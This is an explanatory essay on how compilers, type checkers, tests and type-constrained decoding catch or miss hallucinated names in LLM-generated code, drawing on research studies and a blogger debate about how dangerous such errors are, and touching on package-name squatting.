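# What compilers, type checkers and tests can and cannot catch in hallucinated code

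## How code is checked, and what counts as hallucinated code

In research on large language models, a hallucination is output that seems plausible but is false or has no basis. Invented citations are the best-known example. Models also hallucinate when they write code: they import packages that nobody has published, call functions that do not exist, or use a real function as if it did something it has never done.

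An invented function is usually easier to catch than an invented citation, because a computer will typically stop and print the function's name, whereas a reader has to search for the citation. Programmers also have decades-old tools for finding mistakes early. Compilers translate source code into something a machine can run, and reject much faulty code in the process. Type checkers look for operations that cannot work on the kind of data they receive, and tests run the program on sample inputs. How much of the problem these tools remove depends on when each one examines the code, what it compares the code with, and what researchers agree to count as a hallucination.

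### Five inventions in one script

The Python function below should read a file of customer orders and return a typical order value.

```python
import csv
import ordertools
from statistics import trimmed_mean

def typical_order(path: str) -> float:
    path = path.ensure_suffix(".csv")
    with open(path, charset="utf-8") as file:
        rows = list(csv.DictReader(file))
    amounts = [float(row["net_total"]) for row in rows]
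    return trimmed_mean(ordertools.drop_refunds(amounts))
```

The code reads well, but it contains five invented names. Suppose that nobody has published a package called `ordertools`. Python's standard `statistics` module has `mean` and `median` but no `trimmed_mean`. Python strings have a `removesuffix` method but no `ensure_suffix`. The built-in `open` function takes an `encoding` argument, not `charset`. Suppose also that the order file has an `amount` column but no `net_total`. All five are good guesses, because a sensible designer might have chosen exactly these names.

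Python first parses the file, checking that the text follows the language's grammar, such as whether brackets close and colons are in the right places. A violation raises a `SyntaxError`. All five inventions pass, because the grammar specifies the form of a method call but not which methods exist. Models rarely fail at this stage. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in their *CodeHalu* study of hallucination in generated Python, ran 105,958 code samples from 16 models and found an average syntax error rate of 0.0020.

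The next step is name resolution, which connects each name in the code to the thing it stands for. Many languages do this before the program starts. In Python, according to its documentation, the program's text fixes which region of the code a name belongs to, but the search for the name happens at run time. A tool that reads only this one file could flag a variable that nothing in the file defines, but it would find none here, because the import lines make both `ordertools` and `trimmed_mean` look properly defined.

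Type checking is optional in Python. Mypy and Pyright, two widely used type checkers, perform static checks, which means they read the code without running it. They compare every use of a function or object with a declaration of what it offers. The declarations come from annotations in the library itself or from type stubs, separate files that describe a library's functions and types. With complete declarations, a type checker reports four of the five inventions but misses the column. The rows read from the file are dictionaries with text keys, so `"net_total"` has the right type, and the declarations don't list a particular spreadsheet's headings. Linters, which scan source code for likely mistakes, can catch some of the same errors. Pylint's rule *unexpected-keyword-arg / E1123* covers the `charset` kind of mistake, and its example passes `z` to a function whose parameters are `x` and `y`.

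Python's typing is also gradual, meaning programmers may leave parts of a program without types, and type checkers then skip those parts. Without the annotation `: str` after `path` in the script, a type checker could not flag `ensure_suffix`.

If someone runs the program without type-checking it first, Python executes the file from the top, fails to find `ordertools` and stops with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. If the programmer deletes that line and tries again, the next line fails with an `ImportError`. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* lists this error for cases where the module exists but the name requested from it does not. Both errors appear when the file loads, before anyone calls `typical_order`.

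Programmers can delay an import, though, which also delays any error it would raise. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for changing the Python language, reports that about 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding tests, are already inside functions so that they run only when needed. The proposal, which Python's maintainers accepted in November 2025 for version 3.15, adds a keyword `lazy` that delays loading a module until the program first uses the imported name. In its example, which misspells the real function `dumps` as `dumsp`, the program prints that it has started successfully and that it is processing data, and only then fails. Ordinary imports behave as before, so this affects only programs whose programmers opt in. But a failed import is about the earliest warning plain Python gives of an invented name, and a lazy import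 gives up some of that early warning for a faster start.

The invented method, keyword argument and column are all inside the function body, which Python stores without executing when it loads the file. They can cause errors only when something calls the function. `ensure_suffix` then raises an `AttributeError`. Once that is fixed, `charset` raises a `TypeError`. According to the Python documentation, an unknown keyword argument raises this error unless the function declares a catch-all parameter for extra arguments. Once `charset` is fixed too, `"net_total"` raises a `KeyError` if the data file has at least one row. If the file is empty, the loop never runs and the invented column goes undetected. Each exception stops the program, so finding all five inventions takes five runs.

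A test is code that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. It forces the lines to run, so a test with a realistic order file would expose every invention in the script, one after another. But if the same model also writes the sample file, it may well include a `net_total` column that the real data lacks. The test then passes, and the script fails only when it runs on the real data.

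Other languages do much of this checking before the program runs. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations, and its compiler examines the whole program. Rust and Java are stricter, since their compilers normally produce no runnable program until every name resolves.

| Invention | Python, plain run | TypeScript compiler | Rust or Java compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Error when the file loads | Error before running | No program |
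| Function from a real package | Error when the file loads | Error before running | No program |
| Method | Error when the line runs | Error before running | No program |
| Keyword argument | Error when the line runs | Error before running, if the call spells out the options | No program (the nearest equivalent is a surplus argument) |
| Data column | Error when the line runs on a non-empty file | Usually passes | Usually passes |

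By default, the TypeScript compiler prints type errors but still writes out the JavaScript, so a person or an automated agent that ignores the messages can run the program anyway. When it runs, reading a missing column often yields `undefined` instead of an error. The last row of the table matters more, because it hardly changes from language to language. The compiler doesn't read the data file, so it can't check whether the file has a column called `net_total`. A programmer can declare the columns as a type, and the compiler will then check the code against that declaration. But if the same model wrote both and used the same invented column name, the code will pass the check and still be wrong.

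### What a check compares the code with

A check can pass code that is wrong, which is a false accept, or fail code that is right, which is a false reject. Both happen because every check compares the code with some reference, and the check can be no more reliable than that reference. A parser compares code with a grammar, and Python's import machinery compares a name with the modules it can find on one particular machine. A type checker compares code with declarations that somebody wrote, perhaps carelessly, and tests compare the code's output with what somebody expected.

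In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) automatically built a checker from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers write inside a library's code. It falsely rejected `tf.int32`, a real constant in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because docstrings do not record such names. It also falsely accepted `punctuation_pattern`, an invented argument to scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer` class, because it examined only calls that begin with a library's name or usual abbreviation, and the generated code had imported the class directly. Mypy and Pyright, both far more mature checkers, missed a call that gave NumPy's `random.choice` a list of pairs instead of a flat list, because the type stub left that parameter's type open.

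Whether a name counts as invented depends on which packages, and which versions of them, the code is checked against. Miranda-Pena and colleagues' example of an invented module, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package that was evidently missing from the environment that ran the code. Their example of an invented attribute, `tf.Session`, was the normal way to run a program in TensorFlow 1, but TensorFlow 2 no longer provides it under that name. Their example of an invented import, `joblib` from `sklearn.externals`, worked in older versions of scikit-learn. A model that writes `tf.Session` is using an outdated name rather than making one up, but a check against only the installed version gives the same error in both cases. An invented name can also become real. The same researchers point out that an attacker who notices that models often invent a certain package can publish a malicious one under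 that name, after which the import succeeds.

### The narrow definition and the broad one

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for very different sets of errors, so the definition matters when judging what these checks can catch.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues use the term narrowly. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response that is unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take the relevant facts to be the existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user supplied. Hallucinated code is then "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to grammatical mistakes in prose. To measure hallucination, they count four kinds of Python error: missing modules, failed imports, missing attributes and type errors. This proxy is rough because it would miss the `net_total` column, which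 raises a `KeyError`, and it includes errors that have little to do with invention. When the researchers inspected a sample by hand, they traced a good share of the errors to vague prompts, over 30% on two of their three sets of problems.

Tian and colleagues define code hallucination broadly, as code that looks correct and plausible but fails to run as expected or to meet the requirement. They argue that code has value only when it executes and does its job, so execution should determine what counts as a hallucination. They took programming problems with test cases from the APPS collection, had 17 models write solutions, ran each solution on all the tests for its problem and recorded what went wrong. They counted failure patterns that recurred across several models as hallucinations and sorted them into four types with two subtypes each. They then built a benchmark of 699 tasks and 8,883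 samples from the problems on which each kind of failure was common. The last column below gives the share of samples on which GPT-4 showed each failure.

| Type | Subtype | What goes wrong | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Data compliance | An operation on the wrong type or value of data | 32.31% |
| Mapping | Structure access | Reading a list position or dictionary key that is not there | 10.02% |
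| Naming | Identity | An undefined variable or a non-existent property | 27.74% |
| Naming | External source | Importing a module that does not exist or will not load | 0.57% |
| Resource | Physical constraint | Running out of memory or a similar limit | 0.20% |
| Resource | Computational boundary | Numerical overflow, or a loop that ends in the wrong place | 3.76% |
| Logic | Logic deviation | The program may well run, but the result is wrong | 85.76% |
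| Logic | Logic breakdown | Repetitive or chaotic output | 0.51% |

Whether GPT-4's hallucination problem in code looks nearly solved depends on the definition. On the same benchmark, its rate was 0.57% if only invented packages count and 85.76% under the broad definition. GPT-4 was not unusual. Ten of the 17 models never failed on an import, while logic deviation ranged from 78% to 100%. Logic was the worst of the four types for every model except LLaMA-2-7B, which did worse on naming.

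Neither figure is a good measure of how often generated code goes wrong in practice. Tian and colleagues picked the tasks for each subtype because models tended to fail on them in that way, so 85.76% is a failure rate on problems selected for failure. The 0.57% understates how often GPT-4 invents names. APPS consists of self-contained puzzles that need few outside libraries, so a model has little occasion to invent a package. Non-existent properties, which are also invented names, were counted in the identity row at 27.74%, along with plain undefined variables. On tasks that do require libraries, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. *CodeHalu* tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are out of date, but the gap between the two figures still shows how much the choice of definition alone can change the result.

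The broad definition makes "hallucination" another word for "bug". It includes programs that run out of memory, which need not rest on any false claim about the world. Tian and colleagues accept this and treat errors that halt a program as a subset of hallucinations. Their definition requires code to be syntactically correct, yet in one of their own examples a model kept writing near-identical functions until it hit its length limit, which left a broken file and a `SyntaxError`.

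Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and tried to take a middle position. They define hallucinated code as code that relies on elements that are fabricated, non-existent or unsupported by the context. But their examples include a model that writes a bubble sort when the user asked for a merge sort, where it is hard to find anything fabricated. They concede that hallucinations remain difficult to tell from ordinary mistakes. They propose overconfident guessing by the model as the mark of a hallucination, but a compiler or a test cannot detect that because it has access only to the code.

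Du, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps*, instead rank errors by how hard they are to detect: syntax errors are easy, run-time errors are subtler, and programs that run but do the wrong thing are hardest. This ranking roughly matches the stages that the order script went through. They infer that models learn surface patterns and lack real understanding of what programs do. They may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for this, because errors that only a strong check can detect would be the hardest to find whether a model or a person wrote the code.

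Two more specific terms avoid most of the disagreement. An invented name is a package, function, method, parameter, attribute or field that generated code uses but that does not exist in the software it refers to. All five inventions in the order script are invented names. Fabricated semantics is code that uses only real names but rests on a false belief about what they do or what the data mean. Suppose someone repairs the script to read the real column `amount`, assuming the figures are in euros, when the file stores cents. Every name resolves, the types fit and the program runs, but the answer is a hundred times too large. The repaired script contains no hallucination under the narrow definition, but the broad one classes the error as a logic deviation, along with a loop that skips the last order because of a slip rather than a false belief.

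## The argument that invented names are the least dangerous errors

In a blog post of 2 March, *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Simon Willison (2025) argued that invented names are the least harmful hallucinations a language model can produce. Programmers who try a model often run into an invented method or package early on, and some then stop trusting the tool. Willison, a software developer who had been writing code with these models for over two years, told them they were worrying about the wrong thing. As soon as the code runs, the interpreter stops with an error, and the programmer can fix the line or paste the error back to the model. Systems such as Claude Code, which write and run code in a loop, can make the correction without help. Willison wrote that with code "you get a powerful form of fact checking for free", which readers of ordinary prose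 do not get.

Willison sees the real risk in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, which "happen all the time". Generated code tends to have good variable names, convincing comments and a clear structure, which can lull a reader into trusting it. He advises running the code by hand and watching it work, because neither careful review nor a comprehensive set of automated tests can prove that it does the right thing.

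In this argument, "hallucination" has its narrow sense, and every other mistake counts as a bug. The repaired order script that treats cents as euros would therefore be an example of the real risk. Under this definition, the headline claim is nearly the truism that errors an interpreter catches are less dangerous than errors it misses. The substantive part is the assumption that interpreters do catch invented names and that catching them is enough. Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

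1. The name does not exist where the code runs. This requires that nobody has published a package under that name, and that the installed version of each library lacks the function or argument. The machine that checks the code also needs the same packages and versions as the machine that will use it.
2. Using the name raises an error. The program has to reach the line, the surrounding code must not catch and discard the exception, and the software that receives the name has to reject it, whereas some software ignores arguments it doesn't recognise.
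3. The error reaches someone who acts before harm is done. Somebody has to run the code before anyone depends on it, and the program must not do anything irreversible on its way to the faulty line.
4. The action corrects the false belief and not only the error. Deleting an unknown argument also stops the error message, whatever the model wanted the argument to do.

Willison treats the third premise as a duty, and asks what people who don't run their generated code think they are doing. But running it once may not be enough. Willison admits regretting almost every assumption that unexecuted code worked, and mentions branches that rarely get hit. An invented name in such a branch raises an error only when the branch runs, which may first happen when a customer is using the program. Even an error on the first run can come too late. Suppose a Python script deletes last year's records and then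 calls an invented method to confirm that a backup exists. The records are already gone when the error appears. A Rust or Java compiler would have refused to build an equivalent program.

### When somebody publishes the invented package

When Python fails to find `ordertools`, the unpublished package in the order script, the usual remedy is to run `pip install ordertools`. The installer, pip, then looks for the name on PyPI, Python's public package registry. If nobody has claimed the name, PyPI returns a "not found" response and, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out, nothing harmful happens. If an attacker has claimed it, the same command can download and run the attacker's software.

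This weakens Willison's argument more than a gap in coverage would, because the error message leads the programmer to install the malware. The import then succeeds. The program may still crash on the next line if the attacker didn't write a `drop_refunds` function, but by then the malicious code has run. People call the attack slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

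The attack works only if models invent package names often and repeat them. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) found that they did both. The project began in February 2024 with 16 of the best coding models of the time, so its rates describe old models. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that on average, across 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once in ten tries. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary questions, note which packages don't exist and expect other users to get some of the same suggestions.

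Checking each suggested name against the registry is a defence only until an attacker registers the name, because the registry then lists the malicious package too. Spracklen and colleagues add that the attacker can supply a convincing description, documentation and code repository, so even a programmer who looks the package up may be fooled.

More recent figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. Churilov collected 199,840 responses and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. The models answered without looking anything up, so an agent that searches the registry first might do better. The study did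 not include small models that people run on their own computers, which tend to invent more names according to *Names Can Hurt*.

Churilov concludes that the newest models in the study were about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the two sets of figures were collected differently. Spracklen and colleagues thought package names were too hard to recover from code alone, so besides reading install commands they asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones might help with the question. Churilov read only install commands and import statements. A model that has to recommend packages may well invent more of them than it would use in code, which would make the older figures too high to compare directly.

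Churilov also measured how often the first premise stops being true. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered. One of those packages contained malware, and npm, the JavaScript registry, removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers and defenders register such names too, so the number of attacks is unknown. The obvious targets are the 104 names that all five models invented, yet only one of them was registered, with an empty package. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries took it down. Anyone who had installed one of those packages while the malware was up would have got no error.

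The premise held for about 99% of invented packages over half a year, which supports Willison in the typical case. It is less reassuring about the danger, because registering a name is free, Churilov estimates that a similar search for names would cost about $1,160, and one bad installation can compromise a whole machine.

A correct program can expose a programmer to the same risk. In Python, the name in an import statement may differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, `cv2` comes from `opencv-python`, and `PIL` from `Pillow`. Churilov first counted 26 such imports among the names that all five models invented, but later removed them as false alarms. Yet if a programmer sees that `cv2` is missing and types `pip install cv2`, pip will try to install whatever somebody has published under that exact name, if anyone has.

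### Names that used to exist

Miranda-Pena and colleagues, who counted the outdated `tf.Session` as an invention, give a similar example. A small model had to draw a stem plot, which has a line from a baseline to each data point, using Python's Matplotlib plotting library. The model wrote `plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`, and the researchers call `use_line_collection` an imaginary parameter.

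The argument was real for years, so the model had most likely learned a correct fact that later went out of date. Matplotlib's *API Changes* for version 3.1.0, released in May 2019 (Matplotlib, 2019), recommends this setting because it makes stem plots much faster to display. The setting became the default the next year, according to *API Changes for 3.3.0*. By version 3.6.3, Matplotlib had marked the argument as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists it among the removals. Human programmers had used it too. In *Merge branch 'rohlfing/update-matplotlib-dependencies' into 'master'*, Rohlfing deleted the same argument from a plotting function in a code library at RWTH Aachen University.

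Willison's argument has a problem when two machines have different versions of a library. A developer with Matplotlib 3.7 can run this line without error and send it to a colleague with 3.8, who will get a `TypeError`.

The example contains a second, more important mistake. The instruction was to draw a horizontal plot, but the model didn't set `stem`'s `orientation` argument, which defaults to vertical. On an older version, the code runs without errors and draws the wrong chart. On a newer one, the outdated argument makes the code crash, and a programmer who investigates the crash might notice the orientation as well. The wrong orientation is unrelated to the outdated argument and wouldn't cause an error on its own.

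### Whether an invented name is a warning sign

Chris Krycho (2025), Willison's best-known critic, replied a week after the post with *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Krycho agreed that invented names are the least dangerous errors but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that programmers are right to lose confidence when they meet one, because if models get such a basic and checkable thing wrong, "they will certainly get other, subtler things wrong as well". On this view, an invented method is what programmers call a smell, a surface sign of a deeper problem.

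This argument combines two claims. The first is that people should expect subtle errors in generated code. Willison believes this too, and it needs no support from invented names. The second is that finding an invented name should make a programmer think subtle errors are more likely than before. This holds only if the two kinds of error are positively correlated. Let *V* mean that a program contains an invented name and *S* that it contains a subtler mistake. Then P(*S* given *V*) is greater than P(*S*) exactly when P(*V* and *S*) is greater than P(*V*) × P(*S*). If the errors are independent, finding an invented name doesn't change the probability of a subtler mistake.

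Invented names and subtle mistakes can be correlated only because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of a model's programs use a famous library, where 2% contain an invented name and 10% a subtle mistake. The other half use an obscure library, where the figures are 20% and 50%. Within each library the two errors are independent. Of 1,000 programs, 300 (30%) contain a subtle mistake, but of the 110 that contain an invented name, 51 (46%) do. Krycho's inference therefore works for a programmer who doesn't know which library is obscure. One who does know should expect subtle mistakes in half the programs that use it, with or without an invented name. Willison's advice to choose libraries that have been around for a while addresses this difficulty directly.

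Krycho's footnote suggests a deeper reason to expect correlation, which is that a model works the same way whether it gets things right or wrong. That is a fair point, but the same process can be much more reliable on some facts than on others. For example, thousands of training examples may include a function's name while none show how it behaves on an empty list.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues provide some evidence about differences between models. They ran code from six models on three sets of problems and reported how many programs ran and how many passed the tests, so we can calculate how often a program that ran was wrong. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of programs that crashed, and the second is the share of those that ran but failed the tests, out of all that ran.

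| Model | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 27%, 42% | 33%, 37% | 21%, 42% |
| GPT-4 | 23%, 38% | 43%, 38% | 20%, 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 22%, 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30%, 51% | 43%, 42% | 24%, 46% |
| Granite 3B | 66%, 74% | 54%, 61% | 39%, 66% |
| Gemma2 2B | 53%, 88% | 51%, 52% | 49%, 80% |

Programs from the two smallest models, Granite and Gemma2, crashed most often on every set, and those that ran were also wrong most often. The pattern is weak among the other four models. On ODEX, GPT-4's programs crashed more often than Claude 3's by ten percentage points, but those that ran were wrong about equally often. Crashes have many causes besides invented names. The researchers also give a narrower count of non-existent library features for the three open models, and it fits the pattern less well. On ODEX, Gemma2 used such features in 5.4% of responses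 and Qwen3 in 6%, yet more of Gemma2's programs that ran were wrong.

So Krycho's inference looks sound for telling a very weak model from a decent one, at least among these older systems, but I doubt it can rank good models. Churilov found that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model from the same company, and has no explanation for it. Churilov did not test whether the code worked, so the result can't settle the matter, but few people would take it as a reason to choose Haiku for difficult work.

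A programmer who finds an invented method also needs to know whether, for a given model, programs with invented names are more likely to contain subtle mistakes. The table can't answer that, because a program that crashes on an invented name stops before it can produce a wrong result. To find out, researchers could collect many programs from one model and have people replace each invented name with the nearest real equivalent, changing nothing else. They could then run thorough tests on the repaired programs and on those that never contained an invented name, and compare failure rates among tasks of similar difficulty that use the same library. If the repaired programs failed more often, an invented name would be evidence of other mistakes, even after accounting for the difficulty of the task.

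Even if it does, fewer programmers may get to use it. When an agent runs its own code and replaces the names that fail, the person who receives the finished program can't tell how many methods the model invented along the way, if any, unless they read the log.

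## What type checkers find

A type checker reads every line of a program, including branches that rarely run, so it can report an invented name that no test would reach. Willison's argument holds only if someone runs the faulty line before anyone depends on it, but a type checker can find the error without running the line. What it can guarantee depends on the language, the declarations it uses and how much of the program has types.

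### What soundness guarantees

A type system is a set of rules that assign a type, such as number or string, to each expression in a program and determine which operations each type allows. The system is sound if a program that passes the rules can never attempt a forbidden operation when it runs, such as calling a number as though it were a function or reading a field that an object doesn't have. The usual proof has two parts. *Progress* means that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step. *Preservation* means that every step leaves the program well typed. Together they imply that a well-typed program never gets stuck on a forbidden operation, whatever input it receives.

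Type checking gives a strong guarantee against invented names. If `path` is a string and the string type declares no `ensure_suffix` method, then `path.ensure_suffix(".csv")` has no type, and no well-typed program can contain it. This guarantee covers every input and every branch, whereas a test covers one input and the branches that input takes.

But the guarantee covers only the operations that the rules forbid. Most type systems let a program divide by zero, read past the end of a list or loop forever. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested seven mostly older models on the same programming-contest problems in Rust, Java, C and C++. Rust's compiler, the strictest of the four, rejected 23,416 programs, while Java's rejected 6,996. Yet 11,038 of the Rust programs that compiled failed with a run-time error on at least one test, more than in any of the other three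 languages. This is probably partly because a Rust program stops at once when it tries to read past the end of a list, while a C program may carry on with whatever is in memory there. The study left out programs that ran to the end but printed the wrong answer.

A sound type checker can also accept a program that doesn't do what it was meant to do. A function that is supposed to return a sorted list of numbers but always returns an empty list is well typed. So is the repaired order script that treats cents as euros, since both amounts are numbers. Separate types for euros and cents wouldn't help if the same model wrote the declaration, because a model that mistakes cents for euros will declare them as euros.

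A sound checker also has to reject some correct programs. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever reach a forbidden operation, so a checker that never falsely accepts must sometimes falsely reject. TypeScript's designers preferred convenience and listed soundness among the things they were not aiming for. With the compiler's default settings, these two lines pass and then crash:

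```typescript
const names: string[] = [];
names[0].toUpperCase();
```

The compiler gives `names[0]` the type string, although the list is empty.

### Unchecked regions in Python and TypeScript

Gradual typing deliberately leaves much larger gaps in checking. The parts of a program without types get a special type, called `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript. A value of this type can be used wherever the program expects another type. The program can also read any attribute of the value, call any method on it or pass it any argument. The result again has type `Any`, so one untyped value can turn off checking for everything the program computes from it.

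```python
import json

def monthly_total(text: str) -> float:
    report = json.loads(text)
    report.fill_missing_months()
    return report["sales"].sum_by("month")
```

This function is fully annotated and calls two invented methods, but Mypy and Pyright accept it with default settings. `json.loads` can return a dictionary, a list, a number or something else, depending on the text, so its stub declares the result as `Any`. The type checkers therefore can't check either method call or whether the function returns a number.

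`Any` gets into programs in several other ways. A parameter without an annotation usually has this type, and by default Mypy skips the whole body of a function that has no annotations. Mypy reports libraries that come without type information, but many projects silence these reports with the `ignore_missing_imports` setting. The same setting also silences errors about packages that don't exist. With it on, `import ordertools` passes, and so does every function the program uses from the imaginary package.

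Stubs can be incomplete too. Someone writing a stub can add a fallback that gives every unlisted name the type `Any`. The checker then accepts real functions that haven't been listed yet, but it also accepts any invented function in that module. Stub generators can copy function names from a library's source, but they usually leave the types open where the source has no annotations. A checker using such a stub will catch an invented function but miss an argument of the wrong type passed to a real one.

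TypeScript has close equivalents. `JSON.parse` returns `any`, and a one-line declaration can give everything in an untyped library the type `any`. In strict mode, the compiler reports an error when it infers `any` because a programmer left out a type, but not when a programmer wrote `any` explicitly.

Mypy prints the same success message for a fully checked program as for one that is mostly `Any`. The programmer has to request a separate report to see the difference.

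### Checking types while the model writes

A type checker normally runs on finished code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applies type rules while a language model is still generating the code. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Type-constrained decoding discards any token that would make a well-typed program impossible.

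To define this, let *L* be the set of well-typed programs. The prefix language of *L*, written *L*ᵖ, contains every piece of text that some continuation would turn into a complete program in *L*:

*L*ᵖ = { *s* : there is a text *s*′ such that *s* followed by *s*′ is in *L* }

Generation then works as a sample-and-check loop.

1. The model takes the program so far, *s*, and assigns probabilities to the next token.
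2. The software draws a token *t*.
3. If *s* followed by *t* is still in *L*ᵖ, the software adds *t* to the program and returns to step 1.
4. If *t* is the marker that ends the text, and *s* is already a complete program in *L*, generation stops.
5. Otherwise the software sets the probability of *t* to zero, rescales the others and draws again, without consulting the model a second time.

The text starts in the prefix language and every accepted token keeps it there, so any program that reaches the end is well typed. The loop rarely has to reject a token. In a measurement with the smallest model in the study, the first token sampled was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

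The hard part is step 3. An ordinary type checker judges complete programs and would reject almost any half-written one. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote their own checker for partial programs, which covers a subset of TypeScript. Their main example is a function that should decide whether a piece of text is a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
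  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The model has to continue after `num`, a number, in a call to `parseInt`. A semicolon would break the grammar. Adding `ber` would produce `number`, an undeclared variable, and adding `()` would call a number as a function. Adding `, 10)` is grammatical, but it passes a number to `parseInt`, which is declared to take a string. Meta's CodeLlama 34B wrote this continuation when its output was unconstrained.

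To find which continuations are still possible, the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, accessing `toString` leads to a function, and calling that function leads to `string`. The checker therefore allows `.toString()`, and with that continuation CodeLlama completed the program correctly.

The example also shows that code with a type error can still behave correctly. JavaScript's `parseInt` converts its argument to a string, so `parseInt(num, 10)` and `parseInt(num.toString(), 10)` return the same number. The TypeScript compiler reports an error for the first call, and the program counts as a failure in the study, but the JavaScript that the compiler outputs would have worked.

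The paper gives `num.isFinite().toString()` as a second valid continuation, but JavaScript numbers have no `isFinite` method. If a checker's declarations contained the same mistake, the constraint would let a model use the invented method.

### Why fewer type errors gave few more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. About 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, which explains why earlier methods that enforced only grammar achieved so little. When models wrote solutions from a description or translated them from Python, type constraints cut compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, depending on the task and the benchmark. For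 Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six, the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8% when writing HumanEval solutions.

The paper's published rates let us calculate where the rest of the improvement went. The table covers the 1,020 programs each model wrote from descriptions across both benchmarks.

| Model | Failed without constraints | Of these, failed to compile | Compiled once constrained | Of these, passed the tests |
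|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 680 | 170 | 99 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 409 | 75 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 307 | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 331 | 58 | 34 | 21 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 597 | 166 | 97 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 221 | 36 | 21 | 15 |

The gap has two causes. About four in five of the failing programs had compiled without any help, so type constraints could not fix them. Of the 329 programs whose compilation errors the constraints fixed, 115 were correct, so most had some other error as well.

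The second cause bears on Krycho's claim that a visible error is a sign of subtler ones. Among Gemma 2 2B's programs, 40% of those that compiled unaided passed the tests, compared with 15% of those that needed the constraints to compile. For Qwen2.5 the figures are 81% and 71%, and the other four models show the same pattern. This is close to the comparison needed to settle the question, because the constraints removed the visible error and the tests could then reveal others. But it doesn't control for the difficulty of the task, and possibly few of these errors were invented names. The constraints may also have caused some of the failures. In one case CodeLlama was about to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. When the constraints blocked that, it wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding string operations until it reached its length limit.

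### When the checker rejects correct code

Type constraints can also make a model's code pass fewer tests, an effect that the design of Mündler and colleagues' experiment hid. Because their checker covers only part of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled unaided and applied the constraints only to a second attempt at the ones that didn't. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, constrained the same six models from the start. Unconstrained generation passed more tests than constrained generation in every configuration, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

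The partial checker did harm when it rejected valid code. TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the partial checker doesn't support this. In one problem, a model began to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it had yet to define, and the checker rejected the name as if the model had invented it. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a real function that tests for something else. The finished program passed type checking but gave wrong results. Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real compiler accepted, the partial checker rejected 982, or 23%.

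Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a configuration language simple enough for a complete checker. Grammar constraints raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the researchers removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. The two TypeScript studies are compatible, because constraints help as a fallback for programs that have already failed but do harm when an incomplete checker is also applied to programs that would have been fine without it.

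Neither study provides much evidence about invented library functions, because the problems need almost no libraries and the partial checker hardly supports imports. Miranda-Pena and colleagues constrained models on library tasks, using the grammar they built from docstrings. They tested three small models on three benchmarks. The share of responses with invented features fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in three, while the share of correct programs fell in six. In the stem-plot example, the constrained model dropped the outdated `use_line_collection` and used only real arguments, but still didn't make the plot horizontal.

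*ChopChop* (2025), a more general framework for constrained decoding, can also restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given reference program under a set of rewriting rules. This guarantees something about the program's meaning, but it requires an existing reference program.

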